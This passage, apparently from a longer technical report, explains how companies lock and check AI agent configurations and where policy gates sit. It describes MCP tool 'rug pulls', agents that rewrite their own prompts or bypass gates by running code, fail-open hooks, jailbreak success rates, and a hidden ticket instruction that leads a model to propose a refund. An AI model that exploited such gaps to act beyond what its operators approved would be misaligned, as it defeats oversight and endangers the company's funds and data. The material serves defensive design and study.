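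## How is a specification locked, and how is a mismatch found?

A gate checks the next action, but a company also needs to know whether the agent proposing that action is still the one it approved. The company can check this by comparing policy hashes. The comparison is easy, but it is hard to decide what to record and to make sure the hashes differ only when something relevant has changed.

### Choosing the fields

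Locking a specification starts with listing the settings that determine what the agent does. *KYA* uses an explicit list, so an auditor can see which settings the system monitors. The list includes the prompt, the model, the access level, the tools the agent may and may not use, the agents it can delegate work to, and how people supervise it. It leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment details, because these change constantly and would make every run look like a new agent.

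The paper gives the number of fields as 18 but lists 19. None of them refers to reasoning effort (the setting Anthropic lowered in Claude Code in March 2026) or to the version of the surrounding software. Unless a company stores these in another field, changing them would not change the hash. The list does include the agent's name and description, so correcting a typo in either changes the hash. Adding fields catches more changes but also causes more alarms about harmless ones.

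### Standard form and hash

The program then writes the fields out as text. Many programs use JSON, a format that stores data as named fields, and JSON allows the fields to appear in any order. To a program, these two records mean the same thing:

`{"model":"alpha","prompt":"ask before paying"}`

`{"prompt":"ask before paying","model":"alpha"}`

But they are different texts, so they have different hashes. A toy hash makes this easy to check by hand. It numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position among the letters in the record, and adds the results.

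| Record | Toy hash |
|---|---|
| Original | 5,552 |
| "before" changed to "after" | 5,434 |
| Original wording, fields in the other order | 4,859 |

The company wants to catch the change in the second row, which reverses the instruction. The third row would be a false alarm, so the program first puts every record into a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing it. If the canonical form sorts fields alphabetically, "model" always comes before "prompt", and both orderings of the original record give 5,552. The edited prompt still gives 5,434.

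The toy hash would be useless in practice because anyone could construct a different prompt with the same total. *KYA* uses SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. *KYA*'s canonical form follows RFC 8785, a standard that requires sorted field names and no optional spaces.

The paper's claim that two definitions with the same meaning will have the same hash is true when they differ only in formatting, but not when they differ in wording. For example, "ask before paying" and "do not pay until you have asked" have different hashes. The standard also keeps lists in their original order, so if a server returns the same tools in a new order, the hash changes unless the company sorts the list first.

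A canonical form can also remove differences that matter. An earlier version of the log software in *KYA* converted dates to text before hashing them, so a date and the matching text had the same hash. An attacker could have swapped one for the other unnoticed. The software now labels such values with their type.

### Signing and storing the approval

A hash does not show who approved the record. An attacker who can edit both the prompt and the stored hash can make them match. A digital signature prevents this. The approver signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check the signature. Without the private key, the attacker cannot sign the altered prompt's hash.

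In *KYA*, the company signs the hash when it registers an approved definition. The signature helps only if the people who edit the prompt cannot also sign the hash. Somebody at xAI got around the review of Grok's prompt, and a signature would have added little if that person had also held the signing key.

The system also stores the full definition, because nobody can reconstruct it from its hash. It adds each new version to a history and never overwrites an old one. Every entry records when the change happened and when the database received it. A large gap between the two times can indicate a slow connection, a wrong clock or a backdated entry.

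A separate log records approvals and alerts. Each entry includes a hash that depends on the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. But the software computes these hashes with a secret key, and whoever holds the key could rebuild the chain with false entries. The paper leaves to future work a version that no single party could forge.

### Refusing to start or asking for a review

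To look for a mismatch, the system in *KYA* puts the listed fields of the current definition into canonical form and hashes them. If the result equals the approved hash, the system reports no drift. Otherwise, it looks up the approved definition and compares the two field by field. It might find that the prompt and the fourth tool have changed. It logs the differences and leaves the decision to an operator, without stopping the agent.

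Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose refusing to start the agent. Their "policy engine", a gate that serves all of an organization's agents, stores the hash of each agent's definition at registration and recomputes it when a task starts. An integrity rule returns 1 if the hashes differ and 0 if they match. Other rules return their own probabilities of a violation, and the engine combines them all into a score:

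v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Suppose two other rules return 0.1 and 0.2. If the hashes match, v = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.28. If they differ, the last factor is zero and v = 1, whatever the other rules return. The engine then rejects the agent before the task begins.

Each design causes problems in a different situation. Suppose somebody edits the invoice assistant's prompt at 6 p.m., and the assistant makes four payments an hour, each as a separate task. If an operator reads the alert at 9 a.m., the assistant may have made 60 payments under the new prompt. Refusing each task at the start prevents those payments, but it also keeps 60 suppliers waiting if the edit only corrected a spelling mistake. By the cost rule in the previous section, refusal suits an agent that makes large payments, and review may be enough for one that only looks things up. A company could combine the two by refusing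 to start tasks after a change to the prompt, tools or access level, and only raising an alert after a change to the description.

Neither paper shows how well its design works in practice. The paper by Kaptein and colleagues is conceptual and reports no experiments. The tests in *KYA* confirm that drift detection runs correctly on four types of database, but they do not measure how many alerts concern harmful changes. Both papers were written by people at companies that develop such software.

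### When to compare

A check at task start misses any edit made during the task. If the assistant starts a batch of forty invoices at 9:00 and somebody changes its prompt at 9:10, the remaining payments may go out under the new prompt. With a check only at deployment, an edit could go undetected for much longer. Kaptein and colleagues describe the timing somewhat inconsistently, placing the check at deployment or re-registration in one passage and at task start in others.

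The company could repeat the comparison before every action. Hashing a few pages of text takes far less time than generating a model's reply, but the program must also fetch the current prompt, tools and settings, perhaps from several servers. Kaptein and colleagues limit this overhead by running checks before the task begins whenever those checks depend only on the agent's definition. As a compromise, the company could repeat the comparison before each payment and skip it for harmless reads.

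Even then, the definition could change between the comparison and the action. Loading the definition once, hashing that copy and using it for the whole task can close this gap. An edit to the original then has no effect until the next task, when the check will find it. But an urgent correction also has to wait, unless somebody restarts the agent.

The agent must also be unable to change the copy. Kaptein and colleagues introduce the hash to detect self-modification, because agents that can run code may rewrite their own prompts or create new tools. They concede that such an agent might also bypass the engine by calling a service directly, which would leave the definition and its hash unchanged.

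### Approving updates and preventing a return to old versions

Prompts and tools change for good reasons, so the company needs a way to approve new versions. Kaptein and colleagues treat every change as a new registration, which produces a new hash and retires the old version. Because a policy change takes effect for all agents at once, they recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only flags violations, and recording which policy version was active at each step.

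The company must retire old versions because their signatures remain valid. Suppose version 4 of the assistant's prompt added a rule about disputed invoices, and an attacker reinstalls version 3. A check that accepts anything the company has ever signed would let version 3 run, so the check must accept only the current version. *KYA* refers to TUF and Uptane, two systems for distributing signed software updates, which prevent such a rollback with a version counter, so a device with version 4 refuses an update numbered 3.

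Sometimes the company itself wants to restore an earlier version, as Anthropic did when it removed the word limits from Claude Code's prompt. In *KYA*, this creates a new version. If version 8 is faulty, the operator can create version 9 with the text of version 7 and a note about the rollback. The hash doesn't cover the version number, so versions 7 and 9 have the same hash, and a signature on the hash alone is valid for both. To tell whether the old text is currently approved, a program must check the version history, or the company must sign the version number together with the hash.

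*KYA* has a different safeguard for updates to its risk weights, which set how much a factor such as personal data adds to an agent's risk score. An update recommended from outside the company must have a valid signature, must not have expired and must not loosen the weights. By default, an operator must also approve it.

The paper describes the third condition in two ways. Suppose the default weight for personal data is 12, the company has raised it to 30, and an old recommendation to use 20 arrives again. According to one passage, the software rejects anything that would lower the weight in force, which rules out 20. The formal definition requires only that the weight be no lower than the default, which allows 20. Under that definition, only the expiry date and the operator would prevent the company from returning to a looser setting. Prompts need the version counter because two texts can't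 be ranked by strictness as easily as two numbers.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server sends the agent a list of its tools with a description of each. The agent's software puts these descriptions into the text the model reads, so an outsider in effect writes part of the prompt. In a "rug pull", a server is harmless until the user has approved it and then becomes malicious, for instance by adding "also send a copy of every invoice to this address" to a description.

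Pinning applies the hash check to these definitions. The agent's software hashes each tool's definition at approval and compares that hash with the hash of the definition the server sends later. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a scanner that does this. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that the provider also sign the definition, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and that the user approve any change. The signature shows that the definition came from the provider, but it doesn't protect the user if the provider is the attacker, so the user then depends on the second approval.

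The public MCP registry, a directory where anyone can publish a server, provides little help with pinning. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers and their 72,606 version records in August 2026. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the registry has no field for one. The agent's software therefore has to get the definition from the server and keep its own copy.

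The registry does store each server's general description, software packages and network addresses, so Kraishan could compare these across versions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed something. In 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. For 370 servers (4.2%), the address had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed the server.

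Most of these changes may be harmless, since a rewritten description counts as silent drift. Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a serious security finding in their code, but the findings came from an automated scanner, and a manual check confirmed only 56% of a sample of its findings across all classes. The association also does not show that the drift caused the weaknesses.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry descriptions for 89 days and found that re-checking only the servers that have changed before misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and also checking everything periodically.

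A July 2026 revision of the protocol should make comparisons easier by removing one harmless cause of mismatches. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections.

### Hardware attestation and policy freshness

All these comparisons rely on a program to compute and report the hash correctly. If an attacker alters that program, it could report the approved hash while running something else. With hardware attestation, the processor hashes the code loaded into a protected area of memory and signs the result with a key that ordinary software cannot read. Another computer can then check the signature before it trusts the program.

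*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a design that runs the gate in such a protected area. Each attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds, which is too long to repeat for every step, so the hardware attests the policy hash once per "epoch". An epoch lasts 60 seconds in the paper's hospital example. Within an epoch, the gate only compares its local policy hash with the attested one. If the last attestation is older than one epoch, the gate denies every action.

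An attested policy can still be out of date. Sharma uses vector clocks instead of the time of day to tell which of two policies is newer. Each computer that issues policy updates keeps a counter, and every update includes the latest counts its issuer has seen. An update replaces another if none of its counts is lower and at least one is higher. Changing a computer's clock therefore cannot make an old policy look new, and a signature protects the counts. If two computers issue updates without knowing about each other's, neither set of counts is ahead, and the system has to merge the updates. The paper's formal verification does not cover realistic conflicts of this kind.

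A new policy may also have to wait for the next epoch. For a hospital system that takes 500,000 actions an hour, Sharma calculates the maximum number of actions under the old policy as

(500,000 / 3,600) × 59 ≈ 8,194

According to another passage, an update the gate has already received takes effect after the current action. If so, the number would usually be lower. An emergency signal can also force a new attestation in under a second, unless an attacker blocks it.

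Sharma has not measured the design on real hardware, and the formal verification covers a small model with one agent and 324 distinct states. The paper also mentions StackWarp, a flaw in several generations of AMD processors that can break the protected memory's isolation. The language model runs outside the protected area, so the attestation covers the gate and its policy but not the language model.

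### Changes that leave the hash the same

*KYA* acknowledges that three kinds of change can alter an agent's behaviour without changing its definition. The provider can change the model without changing its name, a tool can return different data, and the documents the agent searches can change. If somebody adds a memo to the invoice assistant's document folder saying that a certain supplier needs no confirmation, the assistant may follow it even though its prompt, tools and settings all match the approved record. The company could also hash the folder, but a folder in daily use changes so often that the assistant would rarely be allowed to run.

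A tool's behavior can also change while its description stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven gave responses that differed from the recorded ones, although the version numbers had not changed. These changes were not necessarily harmful, but pinning the description would have caught none of them. *ETDI* would add a hash of the formal contract between the tool and the service behind it. The hash would reveal a change only if the provider updated the contract, which a dishonest provider would not do.

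Chen and colleagues propose checking the tool's behaviour itself. At approval, their system sends the tool a set of test inputs and stores its responses in a canonical form, without timestamps and other values that normally vary. Later, the system repeats a secret random selection of the tests and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much.

If a changed tool responds differently to a fraction q of inputs, the probability that m independent random tests all miss the change is

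(1 − q)^m

If each test has a 10% chance of revealing a replaced tool, the chance that all 32 tests miss it is about 3%, but this rises to 72% if each test has only a 1% chance. In the researchers' own trial with 32 tests, an exact comparison wrongly accepted a replacement in 0.6% of checks on eight tools. Two other replacements always passed because none of the stored tests revealed the difference. In a trial with a working agent, the check reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 to 9 out of 16. The check cannot detect a tool that gives the right answer but secretly sends the data elsewhere.

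### Is the provider still running the same model?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can hash the model file. A customer of a hosted model never receives that file, so they can record only the model's name or version number. *Recursive Governance* proposes regularly asking the provider about new versions, but this relies on the provider to report every change.

The alternative is to test the model's answers, and Chen and colleagues mention two methods. Model Equality Testing uses a statistical test to check whether a sample of answers from the trusted model and a sample from the service could come from the same model. LLMmap is designed to identify which of a known set of models produced a series of answers. A retrained version with the same name, like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, might not be in that set.

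Neither method can give as clear a yes or no as a hash comparison. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single different answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. The customer also needs a reference sample taken when the model was known to be good. A change that affects only unusual questions may not show up in the tests.

Intermittent faults are even harder to detect. In August 2025, Anthropic's servers began misrouting requests, at first about 0.8% of them. If each request independently had that chance of being misrouted, a customer who sent 100 test questions would have had about a 45% chance (0.992^100) that none went to the wrong server.

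## Where must the check sit, and what if the check itself fails?

Even if every hash matches, a company can lose control of its payments if the agent can reach the bank without going through the gate, or if the gate approves payments when it breaks down.

### Every action has to pass the gate

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, a gate enforces a rule on an agent only if every action that could break the rule must pass through the gate. Suppose the invoice assistant's payment tool goes through a gate, but the assistant also has a web browser with the bank password saved in it. If the gate blocks a €9,000 payment, the assistant can still make that payment on the bank's website, however good the gate's rules are.

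Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent itself asks the gate for a decision and could skip the request, and enforced if the system's design prevents any action from running without the gate's decision. In their view, only enforced compliance gives a guarantee that others can verify.

It can be hard to tell whether a check is voluntary or enforced. In the described implementation, agents call the policy engine before each step. The check is voluntary if the call is left to the language model, and enforced if the surrounding software makes it every time. If a company's agent runs on another firm's service that supplies only logs, the company can detect a violation afterwards but cannot block it.

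A check can sit in at least five places:

| Place | Compliance | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Voluntary | The model ignores or misreads the rule |
| Model's training | Voluntary | An unusual request does not trigger the refusal |
| Agent's own code | Enforced only if the agent cannot change or avoid that code | The agent writes and runs other code |
| Separate process | Enforced for calls that must go through it | A script acts without making a further tool call |
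| Operating system | Enforced for the programs the agent starts | A different program achieves the same effect |

### Rules in the prompt

A rule in the prompt changes what the agent is likely to do. An agent told to ask before paying more than €5,000 will usually ask, but nothing stops the payment when it doesn't. An instruction hidden in an invoice might also override the rule.

Developers put many rules in the instruction files they give coding agents. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined these files in 64 popular software projects and found that 64% of 2,116 statements required an action, forbade one or set conditions on one. For example, "Never push to main directly" tells the agent not to change the main copy of the code without going through the usual steps. Unless other software enforces such a rule, the agent's compliance is voluntary.

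### Refusals learned in training

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that these refusals currently fail open. A model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers called activations. Harmful prompts shift the activations in a particular direction, which leads the model to refuse. In the four models they tested for this, cancelling one such direction disabled refusal, even though other research suggests that several directions are involved.

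Their remedy is to train backups into the model. In each round of training, they find a direction that the model relies on to refuse and switch it off, together with all the directions from earlier rounds. They then train the model to refuse harmful prompts without those directions, while still answering harmless prompts as the original model did. They ran ten rounds and kept the version that best resisted a set of test prompts.

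A test of the backups switched off all ten directions in one model, Llama 3 8B, which then complied with only 1% of harmful prompts. A comparison version complied with 97%. Each round of its training had switched off only the newest direction, so the model could keep relying on the older ones.

Coalson and Hong also tested five models against six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. With their training method, an average of 1.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 28% for the original models and between 2.1% and 11.1% for four other training methods. The difference from the best of these four was not statistically significant, and one kind of jailbreak still succeeded in 21.5% of attempts on one model.

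The retrained models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other methods and about 95% for the original models.

This is a looser sense of "fail closed". The model has several mechanisms for refusing, so losing one matters less, but it does not stop when a check cannot run. A low success rate is also not enforcement. If each attempt independently had a 1.6% chance of success, 50 attempts would have about a 55% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.984^50). The tests also covered harmful text, not tool calls, and training a model for all customers does not teach it one company's €5,000 limit.

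### Code inside and outside the agent

Many developers add checks to the agent's own program, such as a filter on outgoing messages. These work as long as the agent can only choose from a fixed list of tools, but Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent that can run code could bypass them. The company also cannot update or audit these checks separately from the agent, so with ten agents it may have to keep ten copies of the payment limit current.

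A gate in a separate process avoids these problems if the agent has no permission to alter it. The company should also keep the bank password in the gate, where the agent can't read it, as He and Yu's broker does with cloud credentials. The bank will then reject a payment request that bypasses the gate.

But a gate on tool calls can inspect only what the call contains. If the assistant has a tool for running scripts, the call may contain only a file name, and the script it names might read the payroll file and send it to an outside address. Kaptein and colleagues recommend either barring high-risk agents from running code or confining that code to a closed environment that the gate controls. They regard complete enforcement for agents that run code as an open problem.

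### The operating system

A script still needs the operating system to open files, start programs and connect to the network. ActPlane, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, therefore places the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One of its rules reads:

`kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0`

The rule terminates any attempt to make a Git commit unless the project's tests have passed. It applies whether the agent runs Git directly or through a script it wrote earlier.

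ActPlane can also track data. A program that opens the payroll file receives a label, which passes to any file the program then writes and to any program that reads that file. A rule can block every labelled program from the network, so copying the salaries to a new file first does not evade the rule.

Many rules use terms whose meaning depends on the project, such as "the full test suite". ActPlane lets the agent translate these terms into exact commands. Whether to trust rules written by the agent they restrict depends on when the rules take effect. The agent cannot change rules loaded before it starts, whoever wrote them. It can add rules later, but these can only restrict it further. Zheng and colleagues treat the later rules as help for an agent that makes mistakes, and don't claim that these rules protect against an agent controlled by an attacker.

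In a test of compliance with project rules, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives, including filters on prompts and on tool calls. It slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a demanding test, compiling an operating system kernel, by up to 8.4%. In a separate test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

This kind of check cannot enforce some rules. A rule about the `git` command does not cover a different program that does the same job, although the kernel can still block that program's network connections. ActPlane also does not inspect file contents. By the researchers' own classification, 45% of the rules in the 64 projects concern events that ActPlane can check, 38% concern file contents, and 17% concern matters such as reasoning or style.

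The operating system would also be the wrong place to enforce the €5,000 limit, because the amount is inside an encrypted message to the bank. The company could have the operating system block all connections to the bank except the gate's, and have the gate check the amount.

### When the gate breaks

If every payment has to pass through the gate, a failure there affects all of them. Kaptein and colleagues call their policy engine a single point of failure. They consider blocking the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees, and they recommend spare capacity, monitoring, and timeouts that result in a block.

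Whether a gate does block can depend on one line of code. This one fails closed:

```
gate(call):
    decision = BLOCK
    try:
        policy = load("policy.json")
        if policy.permits(call):
            decision = ALLOW
    except error:
        log(error)
    return decision
```

The gate starts from a refusal and changes it only if it finds a rule that permits the call. If something goes wrong inside the `try` block, the program jumps to the `except` block, records the error and returns the refusal. Now suppose a programmer, tired of complaints about late payments, adds a line to that block:

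```
    except error:
        log(error)
        decision = ALLOW    # don't hold up the agent
```

The gate now fails open. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* do this on purpose, but here it may be an oversight. The two versions respond to faults as follows:

| Fault | Original | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| The policy file is missing | Block | Allow |
| A typing error makes the file unreadable | Block | Allow |
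| A bug in one rule causes an exception | Block | Allow |
| The server with the dispute register is unreachable | Block | Allow |
| The register accepts the request but never answers | No decision | No decision |
| The policy does not mention the tool | Block | Block |

If the register never responds, both versions wait indefinitely. A time limit inside the `try` block would raise an error, and the original version would then block the payment. If the whole gate crashes, none of its code runs, and the calling program determines what happens to the payment.

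A tool that the policy does not mention causes no error, but both versions block it because they follow Saltzer and Schroeder's default and allow a call only if a rule permits it. If the policy listed prohibitions instead, an empty policy file would allow every call.

Ordinary tests would miss the added line, because both versions allow the €800 payment and block the €9,000 one. To find it, the company has to cause a fault deliberately, for example by renaming the policy file, and then check that the gate blocks a payment it would normally allow.

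Some faults produce an answer that looks normal. The register might return last week's list, or two registers might disagree. To handle such faults, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) specifies a gate for high-risk actions that labels each piece of evidence the policy requires as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. Only evidence labelled "valid" can support a decision to allow the action. The gate can still be wrong if the register contains a false entry, because a "valid" label does not show that the evidence is true.

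### Defaults in Kubernetes and Claude Code

Widely used software differs in what happens when a check fails. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, lets companies add their own checks on requests to change the system. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* calls these checks admission webhooks. Kubernetes sends each request over the network to a separate program and waits for its answer.

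The `failurePolicy` setting determines what Kubernetes does if that program is unreachable. `Fail` rejects the request and `Ignore` lets it through, as groundcover's *kubernetes admission controllers* explains. Kubernetes waits for a set time limit before applying the setting. `Fail` is the default, according to the conference slides *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*.

Software that comes with its own webhooks can have a different default from Kubernetes. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program are running, uses `Ignore` unless the user changes it, according to *Admission Webhooks* in its version 2.13 documentation. A company that knows only the Kubernetes default could therefore assume that a check is mandatory when it isn't.

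Claude Code has the opposite default. Users can attach a *hook*, such as a short script, that runs before each tool call. The script returns a number called an exit code when it ends. According to Anthropic's documentation, code 2 blocks the call, and code 0 lets it continue unless the script's output contains a refusal. After almost any other result, Claude Code shows an error notice and the call goes ahead. This includes code 1, which programs conventionally use to report failure, and cases where the script is missing because somebody mistyped its location.

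A hook script that times out does not block the call either. By default, Claude Code cancels the script after 600 seconds and carries on. After a hook fails, the call still goes through Claude Code's normal permission system, which may ask the user for approval. Anthropic recommends the permission system over hooks for strict prohibitions.

This default exists because many hooks only tidy up code or send notifications, and a fault in one of these should not stop the agent. For hooks that enforce a policy, users of version 2.1.295 or later can set `onFailure` to `"block"`. Anthropic suggests testing this by leaving the script out and asking Claude to list the files in a folder. Claude Code blocks the command if the setting is on and runs it otherwise.

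The default also has exceptions. On Windows, a hook that fails can block the call if Git Bash, which comes with Git for Windows, is missing. Installing Git for Windows can therefore make a hook that failed closed fail open, even though nobody has edited it. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a hook that exceeds its time limit blocks the call.

The `onFailure` setting cannot help if the hook never runs. Each hook has a pattern that selects the tools it applies to. The pattern `mcp__memory` looks as if it covers every tool on a server named "memory", but it matches none of them. The correct pattern is `mcp__memory__.*`. Claude Code can also run shell commands through more than one tool. Before version 2.1.314, hooks for the main tool, Bash, did not cover commands started through a second tool, Monitor. A user with an earlier version could have had a working hook that failed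 closed and still lacked complete mediation.

### Between the check and the action

A gate can correctly approve a payment that ends up breaking the policy, because the facts may change before the money moves. Suppose two agents share an account containing €1,000, and the policy forbids overdrafts. The gate approves an €800 payment by the first agent. Before that payment goes out, the second agent spends €500, so the €800 payment overdraws the account by €300.

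*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) calls a system *split* if the decision and the action are separate steps, and *atomic* if they form one indivisible step. It proves that no split system can guarantee that an action is still permitted when it takes effect. The proof uses a sequence like the one above, in which a gate permits an agent to write to a file, another agent locks the file, and the write goes ahead anyway. A more detailed policy does not help, because the gate has no information about changes that happen after its decision.

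The theorem assumes that others can change the relevant facts at any moment and that the gate cannot delay them. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions. It does not apply if only one agent can use the account and that agent makes one payment at a time.

Fernandez classes Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, as split. The problem lies in how a company connects such an engine to its systems, and a lock or a database transaction can remove it. If the balance is in the company's own database, the company can replace two instructions, "check that the balance is at least €800" and "subtract €800", with one:

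`subtract 800 from balance where balance >= 800`

The database does this without allowing another payment in between. If the balance has fallen to €500, the database changes nothing and the agent receives a refusal.

If an outside bank holds the balance, only the bank can combine the balance check with the transfer. The company can still combine the check and the update for its own limits, such as the daily cap of €5,000 per supplier. When the gate approves an €800 payment, it deducts the amount from the supplier's remaining allowance in the same step. If the payment later fails, the gate adds the amount back.

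Human approval widens the gap between the check and the action. If the gate refers a payment to the finance manager at 10 a.m. and she approves it at 4 p.m., the supplier may have opened a dispute in the meantime. Fernandez shows that her approval is a second decision, which can also be out of date by the time the payment is made. The system has to check the payment against the facts at 4 p.m. and carry it out in the same step.

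Wu and colleagues propose that when a system allows an action, it issues a *grant* for that exact action, including details such as the amount and the recipient. The grant works once and can expire or be withdrawn. The system checks the grant and the current conditions again before the action takes place. An agent that changes the account number after approval therefore needs a new decision.

In each of 100 repetitions of a trial with simulated transfers, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once and exactly one succeeded. The trial kept all grants in one program's memory, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that the software is ready for real use. The grant also restricts the agent only under complete mediation, which means that the payment tool refuses every request without a valid grant and the agent has no other way to pay.

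## Does a halted agent really stop?

When somebody halts a run, the software around the agent also has to deal with actions already under way. Developers usually build that software on a *framework*, a library that sends messages to the model, carries out its tool calls and offers functions for pausing and cancelling. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these functions in six open-source frameworks and found that in all six, an action could still take effect after a person had cancelled the run.

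### Four promises

LangChain, the company behind the framework LangGraph, tells developers that its interrupts "pause graph execution" until somebody resumes it. A developer could easily conclude that nothing happens in the meantime. Khan argues that the names and documentation of such functions imply four promises:

- **Pause:** an action that needs approval does not take effect until somebody has decided.
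- **Reject:** a rejected action never takes effect.
- **Resume:** an action that has already taken effect does not happen again.
- **Cancel:** no action takes effect after somebody cancels the run or its time runs out.

He checked them with small test programs that contained no language model, so a model's randomness could not have caused a failure. Each program ran a fixed sequence of tool calls and recorded when each action took effect.

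| Framework | Parallel action runs during a pause | Action repeats on resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, in threads | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in threads | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in threads | No |
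| CrewAI | No approval gate before actions | Not tested | Yes, in threads | No, but the timeout is reported late |

### A parallel action runs during a pause

A model can propose several tool calls at once. Suppose the invoice assistant proposes a €9,000 payment, which needs the finance manager's approval, and an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way, which needs no approval.

1. The framework starts both calls.
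2. The payment call asks for approval and waits.
3. The email goes out.
4. The manager rejects the payment.

The supplier now has a promise that the company will not keep. Khan found this failure in all five frameworks that have an approval gate before execution. (CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.)

The manager could not have prevented the email by answering faster, because LangGraph runs actions in rounds and returns control to the calling program only when a round is complete. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 577 actions that shared a round with an approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch. If the company designs the workflow itself, it can put the email after the payment, but it has less control if the model chooses which calls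 to make together.

### An action repeats on resumption

LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning. Suppose an agent pays an €800 invoice and then, in the same step, asks the manager whether to renew the supplier's contract. When she answers, the step restarts, and the agent pays another €800 before it reaches the question and receives her answer.

This behaviour is deliberate. An answer in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, calls it "the contract" between the framework and the developer. It advises putting work that should happen only once into an earlier step, or recording when it is done so the second pass can skip it. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK keep a record of completed work and did not repeat the action in Khan's tests.

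### An action lands after a cancellation or timeout

Suppose the payment tool needs 20 seconds to convert a currency and prepare the transfer, and the manager cancels the run after 10 seconds. The framework reports that the run has stopped. But if the tool runs in its own thread, a separate line of execution inside the program, the thread keeps running and sends the money 10 seconds later. This happened in all five Python frameworks.

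Three of the five cancelled correctly when the tool used Python's asynchronous functions, which a program can interrupt while they wait. The JavaScript version of LangGraph failed even with asynchronous code, because JavaScript offers no way to interrupt such code from outside. Whether "cancel" works can therefore depend on how the payment tool was written, which the manager cannot know.

A timeout can fail in the same way. With a 15-second limit, the program reports a failure after 15 seconds, and the payment goes out after 20. An employee who sees the failure and tries again may pay the supplier twice. Khan had to impose the limit on LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework from outside, because neither had a built-in limit for a whole run. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished.

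The blog post *The Streaming Response That Committed Before the User Said Yes* (2026) mentions an open issue about the OpenAI Agents SDK. According to the issue, Python's standard cancellation methods do not work on a run that streams its output, so a timeout does not stop the work.

### How often does this happen?

The test programs show what the frameworks permit, but the parallel failure also requires a model to propose an action that needs approval together with a harmless lookup. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they did this. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rates varied widely between tasks, and GPT-4o reached 75% on a cleanup task. The other three models scored close to zero through a shared service, but Khan does not trust those figures, because the same models never combined calls through that service even when both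 were harmless. When he reached Llama 3.3 through another provider, its rate was 8%.

He then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three most susceptible tasks. The consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. The action took effect every time a model proposed the combination.

Khan's test program put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so these 215 runs do not show payments going ahead while their own approval was pending. If the request had been attached to the action itself, LangGraph would probably have held the action and let only the lookup through, as it did with the 363 actions in the random workflows. The figure mainly measures how often models proposed the combination on tasks chosen to provoke it.

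Khan got a different result on ordinary tasks, recording 431 turns with tool calls in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations that other researchers designed. In 71 of them, the model proposed at least one action that would need approval, and it never added a lookup to the same turn. Models tended to gather information in parallel and then make changes one at a time, though GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns. Claude never did. Khan calls the fault latent because it stays hidden through a habit of the models that no framework enforces.

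Whether a model proposes several actions at once also depends on the task. Khan wrote five tasks that each required two separate actions, such as releasing software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs. The invoice assistant's payment and email are a similar pair. An attacker can also cause a model to propose actions together. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude.

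Khan found 13 public bug reports from real use that directly describe these failures. Six concern repeated actions, five concern parallel approvals and two concern cancellation. None of the parallel-approval reports describes an action taking effect while somebody was still deciding. Users might not notice when this happens, or might blame the tool, but for now the evidence for it comes from experiments.

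### SoundGate

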